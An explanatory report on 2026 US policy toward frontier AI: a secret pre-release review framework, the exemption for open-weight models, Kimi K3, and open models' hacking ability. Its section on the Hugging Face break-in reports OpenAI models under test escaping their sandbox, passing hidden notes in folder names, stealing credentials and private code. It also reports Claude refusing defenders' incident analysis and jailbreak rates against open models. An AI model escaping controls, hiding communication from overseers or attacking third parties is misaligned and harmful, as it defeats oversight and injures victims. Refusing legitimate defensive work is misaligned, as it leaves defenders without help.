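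OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems, among others. The company had agreed to the process because it thought doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It apparently expected refusing would delay the model longer.

Talks continued after the preview began. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes in the process, according to Fortune (2026). On July 7 the administration gave what Axios called a "green light", and two days later OpenAI released the model to everyone. The restriction had lasted 13 days. This isn't directly comparable to the 30 days mentioned in the order, which run before the first partners get a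 model, because OpenAI's 13 days came after they had it.

### Who gets a model first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were set up to give defenders the companies' best hacking models first. The companies chose the members, although the White House had objected in the spring when Anthropic wanted to add more. On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One of them said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

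A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had just changed both its timing and its scope at the government's request. The denial is true only if it means that OpenAI was free to refuse.

That same week the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for. Its basic job, coordinating efforts to find and fix software flaws, is uncontroversial. But one of CNBC's sources said that the clearinghouse would also give the White House control over which companies could get new models.

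A reasonable argument for combining the two jobs is that officials who can see which systems are most exposed might choose recipients better than AI companies would. A company choosing alone has more reason to pick its large customers, and CNBC notes that the companies' programmes often included them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models.

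Officials could also choose partners corruptly, and nobody outside would know. Conner gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The risk comes from the lack of published criteria, so the government could reduce it considerably by publishing them and the list of partners.

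### The August framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by the order's August 1 deadline. Three days later they presented it at the White House to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not publish it and said they had no plans to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The public knows its contents mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterward.

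Those people told Axios that a model is covered if it is closed, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) takes "state-of-the-art" to refer to cybersecurity, which fits the order's focus on hacking. But the tests are classified, so developers have no public score to compare their models with.

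The wording may matter a great deal because "state-of-the-art" normally means close to the best that exists, a standard that rises as better models are released. Mythos Preview alarmed the government in April. If another company's closed model matches its hacking ability a year later, that model might no longer be state of the art and could go unreviewed, whereas a fixed threshold would still cover it. Officials may have a fixed threshold in mind, since the order calls for one, but people briefed on the framework expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

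Several officials from different parts of the administration review each model for up to 30 days. In mid-August the White House was still deciding what CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of Commerce's AI testing office, would do. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A company can change a model a great deal in the last stages of training, so testing a nearly finished one gives results more relevant to what the public will get. Submitting a model this late also leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

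During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the framework covers more than the order suggested, since companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them. The phrase could also refer to government employees, because the order requires protection against insider leaks.

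The largest companies helped shape these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report that Campus Technology summarises. They asked the government not to interfere with their A/B testing, in which a developer gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. The White House agreed. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting accepted the arrangement, although the White House announced no agreement.

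Companies that were not at the briefings had little information about the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried the lack of information would keep these firms from volunteering. The framework also exempts open models, so some of these developers would have had nothing to submit.

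### Attempts to get the text

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask how officials would classify a model as a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

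The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the AI testing framework. The government first handed over 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out except a few officials' names (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement over the records, but at the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, adds that the office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security.

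National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret. Detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. National security is a weaker reason to hide which agency makes the decision, how long it has, or what a company can do if it disagrees, and the dispute about licensing depends on those details.

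### The case for calling it licensing

Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the review was "voluntary in name only". In his October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), he concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and says when the public can have it, and he thinks these powers together amount to licensing.

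Conner's argument depends on the export controls against Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. Every other developer saw this. Conner argues that OpenAI needed no threat two weeks later because it already knew what the government could do. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, likewise concluded from the request to OpenAI that Anthropic was not a special case.

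People who usually favour lighter regulation have reached the same conclusion. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and suggests that the administration may not know either. Companies would know the requirements under an ordinary licensing system.

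Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. He objects that this president has taken that power without those limits.

### The case against

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and no law forbids releasing a powerful model without a review. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed a permit requirement without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. One person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". On this view, OpenAI listened, made changes and went ahead, as a bank or an airline might when the government warns of a security problem.

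The legal point is correct but should only partly reassure a company. In June the Commerce Department did cite existing laws, and it withdrew its order a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued. Whether or not the order was lawful, Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest public model. A developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider the sales it could lose as well as its chances of winning in court.

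Three episodes before the framework show how officials' wishes and companies' decisions have interacted:

| Model | What officials wanted | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No expansion to about 70 more organisations | Anthropic expanded access in June, after the objection had faded | No known penalty |
| Fable 5 | A pause in the release, according to an official | Anthropic kept it available | A licence requirement; the model was offline for 18 days |
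| GPT-5.6 | A limited release to approved partners | OpenAI agreed | Public release after 13 days |

The best evidence for Conner's view is Fable 5, the closest case to a company facing consequences for refusing a review. But Anthropic had tested the model with the government before launch, so it had not refused one. The episode shows what can happen to a company that keeps selling a model officials want withdrawn, but not that the government would punish a company for withholding an unreleased model from review.

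"Licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 was released, whatever the legal status of the process. OpenAI submitted names, officials responded, and the public got the model after the administration agreed. However, all three episodes predate the framework, and OpenAI said at the time that it wanted a "repeatable process" to replace this improvised one.

The evidence since then is thinner. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on September 3, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Its president, Greg Brockman, cited the US review, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, describes as voluntary, with no preclearance requirement. Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security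 worries*. OpenAI has its own safety and commercial reasons to phase or delay a release, so neither proves that officials insisted on it. Anthropic's and Google's releases under the framework matter just as much, because one company's willingness to cooperate is weak evidence of what would happen to another that declined.

### What would settle it

The most useful case would be a company that builds a closed model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6, declines the review, and releases the model without consequences. That would greatly weaken the argument that the review is licensing, especially if the company were already on poor terms with the administration. CNBC's account of the White House denial mentions no such company.

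If a company declined review and soon afterward received an export letter or lost a federal contract, that would be evidence that the review is not voluntary. The timing alone would not be conclusive, because officials might have acted because the model was dangerous. Internal messages showing that they acted because of the refusal would be much stronger evidence.

The choice of early users is a smaller test of whether the review is voluntary. If a developer gave its model to an organisation that officials had objected to, and still kept its other partners and its planned release date, then the government's feedback was only advice.

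The text of the framework could also settle what happens if the testers still object on the thirtieth day, which the order left open. If the company can release the model anyway, the White House's description of the review as voluntary is accurate, at least on paper. But if officials then refer the model to the Commerce Department for export controls, a company would have to treat the review as compulsory.

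## Why were open-weight models left out of the review?

The White House has not explained why its framework for reviewing frontier models covers only closed ones. Officials presented the framework on August 4, 2026, less than three weeks after a Chinese company announced an open-weight model almost as good as the best American ones. In between, officials threatened that company with sanctions, and much of the American technology industry campaigned against restrictions on open weights. The campaign probably helped open models, but the administration had already favoured them for a year.

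### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. It sold hosted access immediately and published the weights by July 27, as promised. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest known open-weight model, well ahead of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*), so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. But a computer still has to hold all 2.8 trillion, so most home users can't run the model.

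Independent rankings put K3 close to the frontier. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that K3 came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, second on Vals AI's, and first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). When Moonshot published the weights, K3 was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

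On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He said the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" for this and switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios considered ordinary distillation legitimate but objected to covert, large-scale copying. He had written a memo on the subject in April (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

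Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when distillation amounts to theft.

According to CTech, Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026)). It also pointed out how little time had passed between the American releases and the Chinese ones.

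The ministry's point about timing has some merit. Because of the June export order, the public had used Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. In that time, Moonshot could have collected enough of Fable 5's answers for a late stage of training, which may need only a few thousand examples, but it could hardly have built most of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them.

Two well-informed Americans also doubted that distillation was the main explanation. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not think K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought people overstated its effect and that newer training methods were making it less important. Ball's doubt is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed Chinese models were merely copies.

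Still, Moonshot may well have distilled American models. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation could have saved Moonshot months of work without accounting for most of what K3 can do. If so, a policy that stopped distillation would slow Chinese open models but not keep them far behind.

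### The July 24 letter

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang led the industry's response, an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend. A later copy from Microsoft (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Amazon.

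The signatories made much the same case for open models as the White House had in its 2025 Action Plan, saying that they help start-ups and researchers and let customers control their own data. They also argued that customers could avoid paying frontier prices for every task, and that more companies could compete to build models and to sell the chips and services that run them.

They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of what they publish. But they opposed banning them, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that relying on a few closed models is also risky, since these can be breached or fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

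Hugging Face had just provided evidence that open models help defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked it in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days, and no sensitive data left the company. However, a closed developer could meet part of the same need by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

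The letter's signatories said less about how to handle the risks they admitted. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but NTIA had acknowledged in 2024 that evidence of harm may come too late. They also argued against banning open models without addressing whether developers should have to test the most powerful ones before publication, so a supporter of mandatory testing could accept much of the letter.

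Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models, and it publishes its own open models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that many customers use to run open models. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell hosted access to open models that other companies have paid to train. These interests help explain why chip makers, cloud companies and start-ups could agree so quickly, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

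The signatories asked officials not to confuse distillation, a common training technique, with theft. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying. This approach would allow action against Moonshot if it had used fraudulent accounts, but not broad limits on distillation itself.

### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but not address either of his main fears.

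Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights can make this second danger worse, wherever the model comes from. But the criminals who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them.

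He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- It should require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

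Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted such questions to be settled case by case, through testing.

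All three proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow its Chinese rivals, and the third would delay some open competitors. But Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, so self-interest explains its support for the third proposal less well than it would explain support for a ban.

The bigger problem with the third proposal is that a US testing requirement would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to work. He hoped the Chinese government might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which also threaten China. Without that cooperation, mandatory testing would mainly keep American companies from adding to the danger.

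### OpenAI and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI signed the letter, but it had also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but show the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, manage the risks and get the best tools to defenders.

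These positions are compatible, since a company can oppose a ban and still want the government to evaluate powerful open models. The letter opposed only "premature" restrictions, and OpenAI had not specified what its framework would require of open developers. OpenAI also has mixed business interests, because it sells access to closed models that compete with K3 but also publishes an open model and would not want rules that made that difficult.

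David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had fought the executive order, thought the closed labs were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In June he had warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

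The charge deserves to be taken seriously. Large companies can hire lawyers and testing staff and wait out delays in ways a small competitor can't. They also know the officials who write the rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the August framework that most open developers never saw. An open developer also has more to lose from a bad test result, because it can't add better safeguards to a model after releasing it.

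A rule may be necessary even if Anthropic would benefit from it. Amodei's proposal would exempt most start-ups, and a company able to train a frontier model could afford to test it. Sacks's concern applies more strongly to where officials set the threshold, because a low one would cover many small developers.

The evidence that closed laboratories wanted an outright ban is thin. According to Uren, an anonymous source "close to the Trump administration" told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. That account does not name the companies, and Anthropic denies advocating one.

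### Do open weights discourage investment?

Ball made an economic argument against open models that doesn't depend on theft or misuse. He called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress by discouraging companies from investing in better models. He thought that if open weights dominated, private investment would disappear and the state would have to provide AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism".

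Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and earns $100 million a month from it after running costs, so it needs ten months to recover its money. If an equally good free model appears after six months and takes every customer, the company loses $400 million, and investors may refuse to pay for its next model. Six months is realistic because the UK's AI Security Institute had recently estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

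But if half the customers stay at the same price, the company earns $50 million a month and recovers the remaining $400 million in eight more months. Ball's argument therefore depends on how many customers leave and how far the company must cut its price to keep the rest.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) answers Ball with the economics of free software. Linux, a free operating system, reproduces many functions of Windows and macOS, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it and made money from services, applications and data. Stout argues that AI companies can do the same, and can also compete on cost and on how well a model suits a particular task. Free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and customers who switch have decided that the best models are not worth the extra money.

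The last step doesn't follow, because customers may prefer a free model that imitates an expensive one even if the expensive one was worth building. Without the original, there would have been less to imitate. Governments grant patents partly because inventors may not invest if others can copy their inventions immediately. Stout's answer is more convincing for models that Chinese companies developed independently than for distilled ones.

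He is more persuasive on the claim that China is "dumping" models, or selling them below cost to ruin American competitors. A company that does this usually hopes to raise prices once its rivals are gone. Moonshot would find that hard with K3, because anyone with the weights can keep running the model or sell access to it for less.

Investors did not appear discouraged in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in late July that Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices. The valuation predates K3, and Ball's fear may prove more justified if open models catch up completely. Even then, the state would not be the only possible funder, since Meta was paying for open models out of its advertising revenue.

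### The August exemption

Officials left open models out of the August framework. They also included a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to people who described it to Axios. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models from American companies. Officials were still discussing Chinese models separately. A voluntary review would have done little about those anyway, since Moonshot had no reason to submit K3 to the US government.

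The exemption may not last. Mitchell reported that on the day of the briefing, officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models. The accounts of the meeting do not mention any capability or event that would lead officials to do so.

It is also unclear how officials would classify a model that starts closed and is opened later. Moonshot sold hosted access to K3 before publishing the weights, and Meta left open whether it would publish the weights when it released Muse Spark 1.3. If officials consider only whether a model is open now, they could review such a model while it is closed. If they accept a promise to publish the weights, a company could avoid the review by promising and then delaying.

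Open developers disagreed about whether the exemption helped them. It spared them a possible delay of up to 30 days, but some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Nolan. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies (TechCentral.ie).

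The White House had not commented on the exclusion, according to Tech Brew. Its technology strategy, released later that month, did not explain the exclusion either. Stan (2026) found in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* that the 24-page document does not mention open weights. The most likely reason is competition with China. American open models compete directly with free Chinese ones, and a review would have burdened only the American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive, telling Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

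Lobbying probably mattered too. Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to intervene against Chinese open models, and the administration backed off "for now" after objections from Silicon Valley, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the framework briefing.

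That is good evidence that lobbying affected the plans for Chinese models. The evidence that lobbying produced the exemption for American models rests mostly on timing. The White House had promoted open models in its 2025 Action Plan, and officials worried about stifling innovation had already blocked several proposals to restrict Chinese ones, including Entity List designations and new supply-chain rules (Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026)). Huang and his allies were therefore asking the administration to keep its existing policy. A draft of the framework from before July 24 would show whether officials had decided on the exemption before the letter, but the White House has kept its drafts secret.

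### What became of the threatened sanctions

The State Department did sanction five Chinese companies on October 19, but Moonshot was not among them and the case did not involve distillation. The companies were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. One was the start-up he had founded, another was an investment programme that had funded it, and the other three had links to that programme, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report.

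The same day, the administration made public its order against DeepSeek in federal agencies. Two days later, China's commerce ministry protested against both measures in a statement reproduced in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The statement mentions no action against Moonshot, which the ministry would probably have condemned too, so the US had apparently not sanctioned the company three months after Bessent's threat.

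Lobbying by American companies only partly explains this restraint. In June, before K3 or the letter existed, the administration was already holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. By then it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Malay Mail (2026) that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

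## Is it safer to exempt open models or to test them?

Testing the most capable open models before release is probably safer than exempting them, because a developer can't withdraw the weights if someone discovers a danger later. Under the August framework, the exemption saves a developer at most 30 days of waiting. But testing only American models would have limited benefit, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

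### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is what it adds to the harm attackers can already do with ordinary hacking software, closed models they can trick, and open weights already available. The same model can therefore be dangerous to publish one month and add almost no risk six months later.

In a joint evaluation with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts. AISI had given Mythos Preview the same test in the spring. Only closed models had completed the attack before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts with their safeguards switched off.

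In a hypothetical case, a criminal with little hacking skill already has a foothold in 100 companies with networks this weak, and a closed developer's safeguards and account closures stop 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| What the criminal uses | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Open models from before K3 | 0 |
| The best closed model, through its developer's service | About 3 |
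| K3's weights | About 10 |
| The best closed model's weights, if someone published them | About 65 |

Publishing K3 raises the total from three successful attacks to ten, so its marginal risk is about seven. If the closed developer's safeguards stopped only half the attacks, the criminal could already carry out more than 30, and K3 would add almost nothing. A second open model as good as K3 would also add little. But publishing the best closed model's weights would add about 55 attacks, even after K3's release.

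The answer also depends on how capable the models are. GLM-5.2, the best open model before K3, got to step 11 on average. Improving from step 5 to step 11 would not have let this criminal complete any attacks, but K3's improvement to an average of step 17 let him complete some. A skilled attacker could do the whole job alone, so he would use the model mainly to save time.

One success in ten attempts is very little data, and the simulated network had no defenders and a route deliberately built in for attackers. The numbers are useful as an example of how to reason about a release, but they can't be used to estimate how many real companies K3 endangers.

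### How far behind are open models?

The delay between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured this delay by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about equally well, then counting the months between their releases.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and eight required an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

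The second test used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one network, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far over ten runs as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the task results because it had fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

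These results produced the estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before Mythos Preview, a much larger advance, so the study could not show how quickly open models would catch up with it.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, gives a partial answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The three new networks in this test had defences such as antivirus software. On one, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1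 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

Other researchers measured the delay differently that autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, combined several hacking tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability and found that the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

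| Measurement | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July: simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October: combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 3: general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3: general ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI, December: defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

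Some of the variation comes from measuring the gap on different dates. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had replaced it. All these figures count from a closed model's release, so they leave out any time the company had the model before releasing it.

### How well do safeguards in open models last?

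Even before anyone modifies them, the leading Chinese models have few effective safeguards against hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint government tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the government results for other Chinese models are consistent with these findings.

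GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, based on CAISI's tests. But stronger refusals do little to stop someone who can retrain the model, so researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

One method is modular training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module always learned from them, while the rest of the model learned from them only part of the time. Deleting the module afterward removed much of the model's knowledge of virology and left its other abilities largely intact. A developer could in principle publish the model without the module and give the complete version only to trusted laboratories.

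The deletion is not perfect, because a model can work out part of a subject from its general knowledge. In an early experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for one topic did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. A model trained without those stories matched an ordinary model 65 percent of the way through, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering the training data.

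Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the deleted subjects in a larger model by retraining it on about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about each one. The model resisted this about as well as one trained on filtered data, and much better than one that had learned the subject and then been trained to forget it. But a determined attacker could use far more text. Roland and colleagues also call their work preliminary. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and K3 has 560 times as many.

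Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing a subject throughout training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone, though their model had only 1 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the modular idea to models that, like K3, use only some of their parameters at a time. It aims to keep dangerous knowledge from returning when people retrain a published model for ordinary purposes.

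These methods look more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can identify papers about dangerous viruses and keep their content out of the published weights. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant for programming.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, with its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while looking for help with the test.

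The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when models cut off from the internet began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By late June, models taking a hacking test had gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

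The next day the models found a new way to leave notes, by writing messages in folder names. On July 9 one of them used the kind of skill the test was meant to measure to break through the controls around the test and reach the internet. A model then found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

On July 11, a model uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files. Over the next two days, models ran their own code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until July 19.

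Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, then refused to help its staff analyse the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who the attacker was. The disclosure advised other defenders to prepare for attacks by having a capable model they could run themselves, as Hugging Face had run GLM-5.2.

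Both sides of the argument about open models can use this case. The attackers were closed models, so keeping weights private does not prevent every accident. A review before release would not have prevented this one either, since it happened during testing and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. However, OpenAI had to switch off its safeguards to get this behaviour, and Uren warns that anyone could do the same to an equally capable open model.

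The defence is good evidence that open models are useful, but not that the most powerful ones need an exemption from testing. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still good enough to analyse the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1

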